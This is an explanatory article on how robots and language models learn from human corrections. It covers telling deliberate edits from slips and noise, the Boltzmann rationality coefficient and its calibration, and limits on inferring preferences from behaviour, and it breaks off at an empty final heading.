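# Separating deliberate signal from incidental noise in human corrections to AI systems

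## What a correction is and how it can differ from what the person meant

In research on how AI systems learn from people, a correction is a change that a person makes to part of what a system is doing or has produced. For example, people correct robot arms by pushing them onto a better path, and they correct language models by rewriting parts of a draft. Engineers want systems to learn from these changes so that nobody has to fix the same fault twice, but a correction often includes incidental changes along with the intended one. Incidental changes are side effects and slips that the person never meant as guidance.

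Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table and holds it higher than the person sitting there would like. The person pushes the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table, but the push also unintentionally tilts the cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) built experiments around the problem of deciding which parts of a push a robot should learn from.

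Suppose a language model drafts an email: "Priya, please send me the signed contract by Friday." The person edits it to read "Hi Priya, please send me the contract by Tuesday." The person meant to change the deadline and soften the greeting, but also deleted the word "signed" with a stray keystroke and did not notice.

### What the learner can see

The learner, meaning the program that adjusts the system after a correction, has the original and corrected versions. The only information the correction adds is the difference between them, which the learner can compute.

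In the cup example, the difference is a change in features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour or text that a person may care about, such as a cup's height or an email's formality. Losey and colleagues scale every feature from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot's planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 1.0 for keeping the cup upright, and the path after the push scores 0.7 and 0.8. The differences are +0.5 and −0.2, but these numbers alone don't show which change was deliberate and which was accidental. The person touches the arm only briefly, so Losey and colleagues' method has to estimate the whole path the person had in mind. It does this by spreading the push smoothly along the rest of the route while keeping the start and end fixed.

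A common measure of the difference between two texts is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Counted in words, the email's edit distance is three, since one word was added, one removed and one replaced. Counted in characters, it is 14, with three for adding "Hi" and its space, four for changing "Friday" to "Tuesday", and seven for accidentally deleting "signed" and its space. The accident accounts for half of the character count, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the person meant it.

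The reason for an edit may not appear in either the model's response or the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes learning from logs in which each entry holds the original context, the model's response and any edits by the user, but not the user's reason for them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters for which software had drafted clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one edit with no support in the model's inputs. For example, a clinician may have added something the patient said when nothing was recording. Such an edit can be accurate, but a program that has only the inputs and the two versions of the note cannot distinguish it from a fabricated one.

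Jeong and colleagues divide each correction into "atomic edits", the smallest changes to the text that each trace back to a single intention. The new deadline and the new greeting are separate atomic edits. The lost "signed" doesn't fit this definition well because no intention lies behind it, and a program that must give every change a purpose will give it a false one. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to extract the edits and describe the clinician's intent in each, so those intents are inferred from the changes to the text.

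### From a difference to a preference

To carry a lesson over to the next cup or the next email, the learner needs some representation of what the person wants. The usual choice is a reward function, a score for behaviour. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features, and the feature weights express how much the person cares about each one. Take a person whose weight is 1 for closeness to the table and 2 for an upright cup:

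- planned path: 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.2
- path after the push: 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.3
- same height, no tilt: 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.7

The push was worth making because it raised the score from 2.2 to 2.3, but it did not produce the path the person would like best. A learner that treats both changes as intended will conclude that this person likes cups low and tilted, when the person cares more about the tilt than the height. An email can be scored the same way, with weights for warmth, brevity and precision about what the recipient must send.

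In many robot systems, the designer supplies the features and the robot learns only their weights. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot attaching a leg to a chair. It might start with features for the leg's angle and the chair's orientation, and have to learn that the angle matters more. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider. If the robot has features for height and path length but none for tilt, no choice of weights can represent a preference for keeping a cup upright. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the real person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports that pushes about a missing feature still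 change what the robot learns about the features it does have. Likewise, an email assistant that tracks only formality and length can interpret the removal of "signed" only as a preference for shorter emails.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for choosing among hypotheses as evidence comes in. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the case of the missing word, suppose that before the edit the learner gives a probability of 10% to "an unsigned contract will do" and 90% to "the contract must be signed". If an unsigned contract will do, the person deletes the word half the time. If it must be signed, the person deletes the word only by accident, say once in a hundred edits. The products are 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Since 0.05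 is about 85% of their sum, one accidental deletion raises the learner's probability that an unsigned contract will do from 10% to about 85%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips. If the rate is one in ten edits instead of one in a hundred, the same deletion raises the learner's confidence only to 36%. If the rate is zero, it raises the learner's confidence to 100%. Many methods represent the assumed reliability of a person with one number, the rationality coefficient β, which ranges from zero for someone who picks options at random to infinity for someone who always picks the best.

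### How a correction differs from other feedback

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) distinguish kinds of feedback by the options the person was choosing from, whether those options were explicit or implicit.

| Feedback | With the cup | With the email | Options the person had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through the whole task | Writes the email from scratch | Every possible path or text |
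| Comparison | Watches two paths and picks one | Reads two drafts and picks one | The two on show |
| Command to stop | Switches the robot off | Cancels the draft | Stopping it or letting it go on |
| Correction | Pushes the arm in mid-motion | Rewrites part of the draft | Changes to the version at hand |

A correction can be understood only in relation to the behavior it corrects, so Mehta and Losey store each one as a pair, the robot's own motion and the snippet that the person changed. A demonstration, by contrast, is a single complete path. A correction also gives no information about what all the options had in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room to a goal while avoiding a rug. Every corrected path still ends at the goal, so a correction made halfway does not show that the person wants the robot to get there. A full demonstration does, because the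 person could have led the robot elsewhere. A command to stop is more limited still, since it implies that halting is better than carrying on but does not indicate what the robot should have done instead.

The options a person was choosing from when they made a correction are implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get them wrong. In the cup example, the tilt is some evidence of what the person likes if they could have lowered the cup without tilting it, but it is no evidence if the arm's joints made a level push impossible.

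Robotics and language modelling also tend to use corrections differently. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) treats learning a reward function, rather than directly updating the robot's rule for action, as one of the features of learning from corrections. With text, developers can skip the reward function and train the model on the edited version itself. Training on the edited email would teach the model to leave out "signed", with no step for checking whether the omission was deliberate.

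### How corrections depart from intent

Random slips are the most familiar reason a correction differs from what the person meant. A person's hand shakes or lands slightly off as they push a robot arm, and the cup goes two centimetres too far left on one push and two too far right on the next. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues measured slips in typing by having 168,960 volunteers copy fifteen sentences each for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). The finished text had an average error rate of 1.17% (edit distance divided by length), even though participants could fix their mistakes. At that rate, a 600-character email would contain about seven errors. On phones, the rate was 2.3% among the 37,370 volunteers in *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019). These figures show that slips are common, but they don't predict how many a given edit will contain, because copying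 sentences at speed differs from editing one's own email.

Other errors recur in the same direction. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) had 59 people hold the handle of a robot as it traced an ellipse, and told them not to drag on it or push it. Participants still exerted force, in a pattern that differed from person to person but repeated across laps and trials. Over three days of practice, the forces fell significantly only for people who saw live feedback on a screen, and only when the robot's speed departed from that of natural human movement. These participants were following a robot, not correcting one, but people use the same arm to correct a robot, so similar biases are likely to end up in their corrections. Similarly, when people type on touchscreens, their fingers land systematically to one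 side of the keys, which can produce the same wrong letters repeatedly.

The tilted cup belongs to a different group, the side effects of limited control. The person has one hand on a machine with several joints, so moving one feature often moves another. The features of text are also coupled, even though anyone can change a single word without changing the words around it. Adding "Hi" makes the email longer as well as warmer, when the person wanted the warmth and has no view about the length.

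People also stop correcting once the result is good enough. Someone who would ideally have the cup ten centimetres lower may push it down seven and let go. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) worked with 876 corrections from 120 people, and they point out in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that the corrected motion may be an acceptable recovery rather than the behaviour the person wants overall. The same is true of editing. A person in a hurry corrects a wrong deadline but leaves a clumsy closing line, and a learner that treats untouched text as approved will keep producing clumsy closing lines.

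A correction can also rest on a mistaken belief. Wang and Fitzgerald note that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. A person may shove the arm away from a laptop it was never going to hit. In the email, the person may move the deadline to Tuesday believing the lawyers meet on Wednesday, when the meeting is actually the following week. The change is entirely deliberate, but it misleads the learner about what the person wants, which is to have the contract in time for the meeting.

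Finally, people change their minds. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that what a person wants from a robot can vary between tasks and between days, although their model holds it constant within a task. Someone might want the cup low while a child is in the room and not care an hour later. They might soften the greeting to Priya this week because last week's email caused offence. A learner that pools such corrections will learn an average that suits neither occasion.

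### Noise and bias

What a learner can do about these errors depends largely on how they behave under repetition. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines random error as the part of a measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and whose long-run average is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error is what remains. Applied to corrections, random error is noise and systematic error is bias:

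observed change = intended change + bias + noise

Suppose a person intends no tilt at all, and five pushes tilt the cup by 6, 10, 7, 11 and 6 degrees. If the long-run average is 8 degrees, the bias is 8 and the noise in the five pushes is −2, +2, −1, +3 and −2. The error that noise leaves in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pushes, so with noise of about 2 degrees per push, a hundred pushes leave an error of about 0.2 degrees. But the bias is still 8 degrees, and the learner is now more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, if softening an email's tone adds three words on average, a hundred softened emails will make it look as if the person prefers longer emails, when they don't. Stopping early also causes bias, because the person who wants ten centimetres and settles for seven is short by three each time.

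The way a feature is measured can turn noise into bias. If half of a person's pushes tilt the cup 8 degrees to the left and the other half tilt it 8 degrees to the right, the signed angle averages zero, but the distance from upright averages 8 degrees because it can't be negative. Accidental deletions also push a feature in one direction, since they can remove the word "signed" from an email but can't add it.

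### Two opposite errors

A learner can mistake an accidental change for an instruction. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning. The learner's estimate of what the person wants shifts, and the person has to make further corrections to undo the shift. This is one form of over-updating, which means changing beliefs or behaviour further, or more widely, than a correction justifies. A learner can also dismiss a deliberate correction as an accident. Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. An email assistant that ignores every one-word deletion will keep asking for signed contracts after someone deletes "signed" by accident, but it will also keep writing "unfortunately" for a person who deletes that word every morning.

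Robot engineers have traditionally accepted the risk of dismissing deliberate corrections. Under the most common scheme, impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring while someone pushes it and then returns to its original path, treating the push as a disturbance. Losey and colleagues compared such a robot with one that learned from pushes, using ten participants and three tasks with a cup. Participants spent significantly less time and force correcting the learning robot. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they rated it 5.10, against 1.70 for the robot that ignored their pushes. The tasks favored the learning robot because each required correcting only one feature weight, which left little else for an accidental change to disturb.

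The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A person whose push had no lasting effect finds out within seconds and pushes again. If an email assistant has learned to leave out "signed", the person may find out only when an unsigned contract arrives.

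## The rationality coefficient and how much to trust a correction

The Boltzmann model is the most common way to turn the rationality coefficient β into probabilities. Under this model, people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards, and β sets how much more likely.

### The Boltzmann model

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one:

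P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

At β = 0 every term equals 1, which makes all the options equally likely.

Suppose the person beside the robot arm could lower the cup upright, lower it tilted, or do nothing, and the learner is weighing two hypotheses. If the person wants only a low cup, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. If they also want the tilt, the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The person lowers the cup tilted. At β = 1, the three terms are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, totaling 5.37. Someone who wants only a low cup would therefore tilt it 1.65 ÷ 5.37 = 31% of the time, and someone who also wants the tilt would tilt it 2.72 ÷ 5.37 = 51% of the time. With equal priors, the learner now believes the person wanted the tilt with probability 51 ÷ (51 + 31), or about 62%.

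| β | Chance of a tilted push if they want only a low cup | Chance of a tilted push if they want the tilt | Belief that they wanted the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 35% | 51% |
| 1 | 31% | 51% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

The push is identical in all three rows. The email example works the same way if the person can fix the deadline and keep "signed", fix the deadline and drop "signed", or leave the draft alone. With those rewards, after one stray keystroke, a learner that assumes β = 10 assigns 99% probability to the conclusion that an unsigned contract is acceptable.

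A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. On a scale from 0 to 1, β = 1 describes a careless person, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it describes a nearly perfect one. (Whether a learner can separate the two from behaviour alone is a further problem.)

Evidence also accumulates. In the cup example, each tilted push multiplies the odds that the person wants the tilt by exp(0.5β), so ten tilted pushes at β = 1 give the same 99% probability as one push at β = 10. If the arm tilts the cup every time someone pushes it, a low β only delays the wrong conclusion.

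### Where the formula comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. In their model, such a person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best option would.

Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. Someone who wants only a low cup could earn 0.66 on average by lowering it upright 51% of the time, tilting it 31% of the time and otherwise doing nothing, or by lowering it upright 66% of the time and otherwise doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, on the grounds that any other pattern would build in an assumption for which the learner has no evidence. The first pattern has an entropy of 1.02 and the second 0.64. The first is the highest possible for that average, and the pattern is the Boltzmann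 distribution with β = 1. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β (here, 0.34 to β = 1 and 0.003 to β = 10), so the "good enough" and Boltzmann descriptions of a person are equivalent.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula another way for choices between two options. The person adds a random error to the reward of each option and picks the higher total. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and β is one divided by the spread of the errors. Here the person tries for the best option but misjudges it, whereas Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person who is content with less than the best.

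Neither derivation fits all the errors people make in corrections. Someone who always stops pushing at seven centimetres when they want ten is quite predictable, so the highest-entropy pattern describes them poorly.

Slips of the hand fit the Boltzmann model less well, because the model makes an error rarer the more reward it loses. Suppose the person is choosing only between keeping "signed" and deleting it, and deleting it loses 0.5 of reward. A slip rate of one in a hundred then corresponds to β = 9.2. If deleting the word loses 1 instead, the same β implies one slip in about 9,800. But a stray keystroke is as likely to hit an important word as an unimportant one. People may catch more of the serious mistakes on rereading, but for the ones they miss, the model greatly overstates how strongly the loss of an important word indicates intent.

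### What else the person could have done

Jeon and colleagues treat a push on a robot arm as a choice among all the displacements the person could have given the arm at that moment. A "grounding function" turns each possible displacement into a complete path by spreading it smoothly along the route, as Losey and colleagues do. The learner then compares the reward of the actual path with the rewards of the paths that other pushes would have produced. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this framework to six kinds of feedback, including corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies a narrower version in which a correction is a comparison between the improved path and the robot's own.

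The list of options can matter more than β. When the arm's joints rule out a level push, the person can only give a tilted push or not push at all. At β = 10, someone who wants only a low cup would push 99.3% of the time, and someone who wants the tilt would push almost always. The tilted push hardly distinguishes between them, so the probability the learner assigns to the person wanting the tilt stays at about 50%. If the learner wrongly includes the level push among the options, that probability jumps to 99%. With text, the person can usually type anything, but some editing tools only let them accept or reject a suggested sentence, so someone may reject a sentence over one bad phrase without objecting to the rest.

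Options also differ in how much work they take, which the basic formula ignores. A learner can account for this by subtracting a penalty for effort:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × (reward − λ × effort))

Here λ is how much the person minds the effort. Say λ is 1, and lowering the cup upright takes 0.6 units of effort because the person has to steady the arm's wrist, while lowering it tilted takes 0.1. For someone who wants only a low cup, the net rewards are 0.4 upright, 0.4 tilted and 0 for doing nothing, so even at β = 10 they tilt it about half the time. For someone who wants the tilt, the net rewards are −0.1 upright, 0.9 tilted and 0 for doing nothing. After a tilted push, the learner's belief that the person wanted the tilt is 67%, compared with 99% when it ignored effort.

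The penalty also changes how a learner should interpret what people leave uncorrected. If a clumsy closing line lowers the reward by 0.1 and fixing it carries an effort penalty of 0.2, even a perfectly reliable editor will leave it. The same editor may delete a whole sentence that needed only a different verb, because deleting is quicker than rewording.

### Measuring a person's β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measure β from people's behavior. They note that earlier systems either omitted β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. To calibrate β, they tell a person which reward function to pursue, record what the person does, and find the β that makes those choices most probable. Because the learner is given the reward function, it can attribute any departure from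 the best choice to error.

An experimenter might ask someone to lower the cup and keep it upright, then watch twenty attempts. Suppose the person lowers it upright twelve times, tilts it six times and does nothing twice. The average reward is (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.75. The Boltzmann formula gives the same average when β is about 1.7, so that is the best-fitting value. If this person later makes a tilted push when the learner doesn't know what they want, the learner's belief that they wanted the tilt rises to 70%. Someone who lowered the cup upright nineteen times and tilted it once would have a β of about 6.1, and the same push from them would raise the belief to 95%. An experimenter could estimate an editor's β in the same way, by asking them to make twenty emails more formal without changing the content and counting the changes in content.

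A short calibration can overestimate how reliable a careful person is. Someone who makes no mistakes in twenty attempts gets an infinite β, and a single later mistake then reduces the probability of the true reward function to zero. A person who makes a mistake once in fifty attempts has a 67% chance of making none in twenty. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes an experimenter can give a person a reward function to pursue, which may be difficult outside the laboratory.

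### Tests with simulated and real people

In the main experiments, Ghosal and colleagues calibrated using five responses for each of four randomly chosen reward functions. They then collected five more responses about an unknown reward function and had the learner infer it. They tested demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and commands to stop, but not corrections, so their results apply to pushes and edits only by analogy.

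Ghosal and colleagues tested the learner on a ten-by-ten grid with a goal in one corner and squares in four colours, each worth a different amount. They scored the learner by its regret, which is 0 if the behaviour it learned earns as much as the best possible behaviour and 1 if it earns no more than moving at random.

They began with simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. A learner that fitted β from the calibration data did about as well as one given the true value. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that, but its regret was about the same as the other two learners' when people were more reliable.

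Next they simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Some were short-sighted and undervalued later rewards, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a path, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases. When a simulated person had both, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so 0.11 and 0.05 are hard to tell apart. Fitting β gave no improvement for optimism and pessimism, and only a slight, non-significant one for short-sighted commands to stop.

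The partial success makes sense because the coefficient is a single number, which can reduce how much a learner relies on a biased person's behaviour but can't represent the direction of the bias. Fitting failed when every candidate reward function explained the biased behaviour about equally well.

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and for each function Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the feedback on the other four. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by moving the grid at six steps a second and letting the marker keep sliding in the same direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02)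 but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly anyway. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose the kind of feedback (p = 0.0001).

Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be for others, and the contrast between the two interfaces was part of the study's design. Still, pushing a heavy arm with several joints is more like using the sliding marker than choosing between two pictures without time pressure, so a default of β = 1 may well give physical corrections too much weight.

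### Why too much trust does more harm than too little

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β accurately to err on the low side. In the cup example, a careless person with a true β of 1 who wants only a low cup will still tilt it 31% of the time, and each time a learner that assumes β = 10 becomes 99% sure of something false. A careful person with a true β of 10 nearly always keeps the cup level while pushing it down. A learner that assumes β = 1 is then only 62% sure of the right answer, instead of the 99% it could have reached, but it still favors that answer.

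Log loss puts the two mistakes on one scale. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the person and stays at 50% has a log loss of 0.69. The table gives the average log loss after a person who wants only a low cup has had one opportunity to correct the robot.

| Person | Learner assumes β = 1 | Learner assumes β = 10 |
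|---|---|---|
| Careless (true β = 1) | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Careful (true β = 10) | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Underestimating the careful person's β adds 0.44 to the loss. Overestimating the careless person's β adds 1.00, and the learner would have done better to ignore the correction. As the assumed β falls towards zero, the loss only approaches 0.69, but it has no upper limit as the assumed β rises. If the learner assumes β = 100, the average loss with the careless person is more than 15.

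Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. The most relevant to slips is that the probability of any suboptimal choice under the true reward function has a ceiling that shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. This is why one slip can do so much damage. In the cup example, the ceiling is exp(−0.5β), which is 61% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 10.

Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. The proof covers only the two extremes, β = 0 and β approaching infinity, and the claim can fail in between. For example, if the person can't lower the cup without tilting it, the robot's belief after a tilted push that the person wanted the tilt is 50% at β = 0, 55% at β = 2, and 50% again at β = 10.

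The remaining proposition makes underestimating β seem harmless. It states that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function makes their choices at least as probable as any other does, whatever β the learner assumes. The proof compares the numerator of the Boltzmann formula across reward functions but omits the denominator, which generally differs between them.

The learner in the cup example can reach the wrong conclusion if we add a third hypothesis, that the person can't stand any tilt, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A perfectly reliable person whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 always lowers the cup upright. At an assumed β of 1, an upright push has a probability of 51% under the true rewards but 58% under the third hypothesis. After twenty upright pushes, the learner favours the third hypothesis over the true rewards by thirteen to one. This β predicts frequent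 mistakes, so the learner attributes their absence to a stronger dislike of tilting.

So underestimating β can cause problems even when the person is reliable, because the learner finds out what the person likes but can misjudge how much they like it. This is consistent with the simulations, where underestimating β barely affected regret but increased the error in the learned reward values. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to different reward values leading to the same behaviour. The error would start to matter in a situation that forces a trade-off, such as when a robot has to choose between tilting the cup slightly and taking a long detour.

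Assuming a lower β also slows learning. The learner needs one upright push to assign 99% probability to the person wanting only a low cup if it assumes β = 10, ten if it assumes β = 1, and a hundred if it assumes β = 0.1. A person standing beside a robot might put up with ten pushes, but someone who corrects the same habit in an email assistant once a week would need nearly two years to make a hundred edits.

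A learner that chooses its own questions can choose poorly if it misjudges how reliable people's answers are. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for everything performed worse, largely because it underestimated how reliable comparisons were and so chose the wrong questions.

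On balance, the advice to err low is sound for a designer unsure between, say, β = 1 and β = 3, but it is a poor reason to set β close to zero, particularly where corrections are rare.

### One β for each kind of feedback, person or question

The same person can be clumsy with a robot arm and precise when choosing between two videos, so Jeon and colleagues let each kind of feedback have its own β. The learner computes the probability of each piece of feedback using the β for its kind, then multiplies the probabilities together. Suppose a person tilts the cup while pushing it down, and later picks a level path over a tilted one. If the learner uses β = 1 for both, the push and the comparison cancel out, and its belief that the person wanted the tilt returns to 50%. If it uses 1 for the push and 5 for the comparison, that belief falls to 12%.

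The most useful kind of feedback can also depend on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people were less rational, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β. A noisy person choosing among every possible path will often pick one that reveals little, while a comparison can leave those paths out.

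Much of the recent work on varying β comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a program called a reward model learns to score responses from their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

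Single noise settings remain common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* fixes the spread of the errors at 1 "for simplicity", and Wang and Fitzgerald use one noise setting in their model of robot corrections. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that even one β for each person can be too coarse, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. The survey also describes methods that use these differences to decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

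*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates β from people's characteristics, using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The program alternates between improving the reward model and improving the estimates of reliability, holding one fixed while it improves the other. Being aged 55 to 64 added 0.283 to β relative to the baseline group, being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.203, and being fluent in English added 0.009.

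All these differences were statistically significant, but they are not equally important. If the baseline β were 1, someone comparing two responses whose rewards differ by 1 would pick the better one 73% of the time. Adding 0.283 to β raises that to 78%, while adding 0.009 raises it by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The method assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so a group with different tastes will look less rational than a group that agrees with the majority.

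An individual's reliability is hard to estimate from very little feedback. *PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage, a statistical technique that pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, and pulls hardest where there is the least data. It estimates a slope and an offset that adjust the reward model's scores for each rater, and the slope multiplies the scores much as β does. Applied to corrections, shrinkage would help with the person who made no mistakes in twenty attempts. Suppose the group's average β is 2 and the learner gives that average the weight of twenty observations. If someone's own five corrections suggest a β of 6, their estimate would be (5 × 6 + 20 × 2) ÷ 25 = 2.8. If they had made a hundred corrections that suggested the same β, it would be 5.3.

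Other researchers set β separately for each question. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper from 2024, adjusts it for how difficult the question is, using signs such as the time a person spends on it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that this also discounts people who get a difficult question right. They adjust β according to the answer that the person gave. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets:

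β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion is needed before β falls, and k sets how sharply it falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and an answer with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02.

To test the method, Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four in a dataset of questions designed to provoke biases. A language model trained on these labels with the usual β of 1 gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. Lower fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5 were no better. Training with β set separately for each answer raised the model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%.

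A fixed β does not change which answer scores higher here, because a reward model can compensate by scaling the difference in reward. When three labels out of four favour the biased answer, the best fit requires β × (difference in reward) to equal the logarithm of 3, or 1.1. The biased answer therefore scores 1.1 higher than the correct one at β = 1, and 11 higher at β = 0.1. Setting β separately for each answer changes how much each label counts. While the two answers' scores are still close, each label shifts them in proportion to its β, so one correct label at 0.98 outweighs three biased ones at 0.02. A low β for all of a person's edits is still a fixed β, so it would not stop a reward model from learning a slip that they make most of the time.

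Horter and colleagues constructed their biased labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on the mixture of errors that real annotators make. The method also depends on how accurately the judge identifies bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human preferences to discount risks paternalism.

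## Whether noise can be told apart from preference at all

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make mistakes in a particular way. A more ambitious learner would drop that assumption and try to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough for this.

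### One behaviour, many explanations

They split a person into two parts. The reward function is what the person wants, and the "planner" is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and slip. They also let the learner know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so a shortage of data plays no part in the argument. It has six steps:

1. Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour.
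2. The learner therefore needs another reason to prefer one pairing, and the usual one is Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pairing.
3. Some absurd pairings are about as simple as a pairing can be. A program for any pairing can also produce the behaviour with a little extra code, so no pairing can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The absurd ones need only that program and a few more lines.
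4. Reversing both parts of a pairing leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. The reversed person wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.
5. The pairing that people would find reasonable takes a longer program than the absurd ones.
6. So a learner that prefers simple explanations will pass over the reasonable pairing.

For the tilted cup, the pairings include these:

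| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| A low, upright cup | Aims for it, but their hand tilts the cup on the way down |
| A low, tilted cup | Does exactly what they want |
| Nothing at all | Pushes like this anyway |
| To push in exactly this way | Does exactly what they want |
| A high, tipped-over cup | Aims for the opposite, and their hand tilts the cup on the way down |

All five explanations fit the push. Watching the person use a different arm might rule out a taste for tilted cups, because someone with that taste would tilt the cup on any arm. It could not rule out that the person wants nothing, or wants only to push in this way, because those explanations fit whatever the person does next. A person who wants the cup tipped over but aims for the opposite will always behave like one who wants it upright. The missing "signed" has similar explanations. The person may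 want a signed contract and have slipped, or want an unsigned one, or want no contract at all and be very bad at preventing it.

Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee a robot low regret, either. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

The weak point is step 5, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and defend with mostly qualitative arguments. One argument is that a reasonable account of a person has to describe their biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational. Their views differ across cultures, and they sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.

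This shows that the reasonable pairing is complicated, but not that the alternatives are simpler. The behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so the shortest program that produces it is also long. If that program works by combining real wants with real slips, the reasonable pairing is the simplest, and the absurd pairings are slightly longer.

Step 4 holds despite this objection. Even if the reasonable pairing is the simplest, it is only a few symbols shorter than its reverse. A gap that small can depend on the choice of programming language, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants a cup upright or tipped over. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone.

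### Reward scale and β

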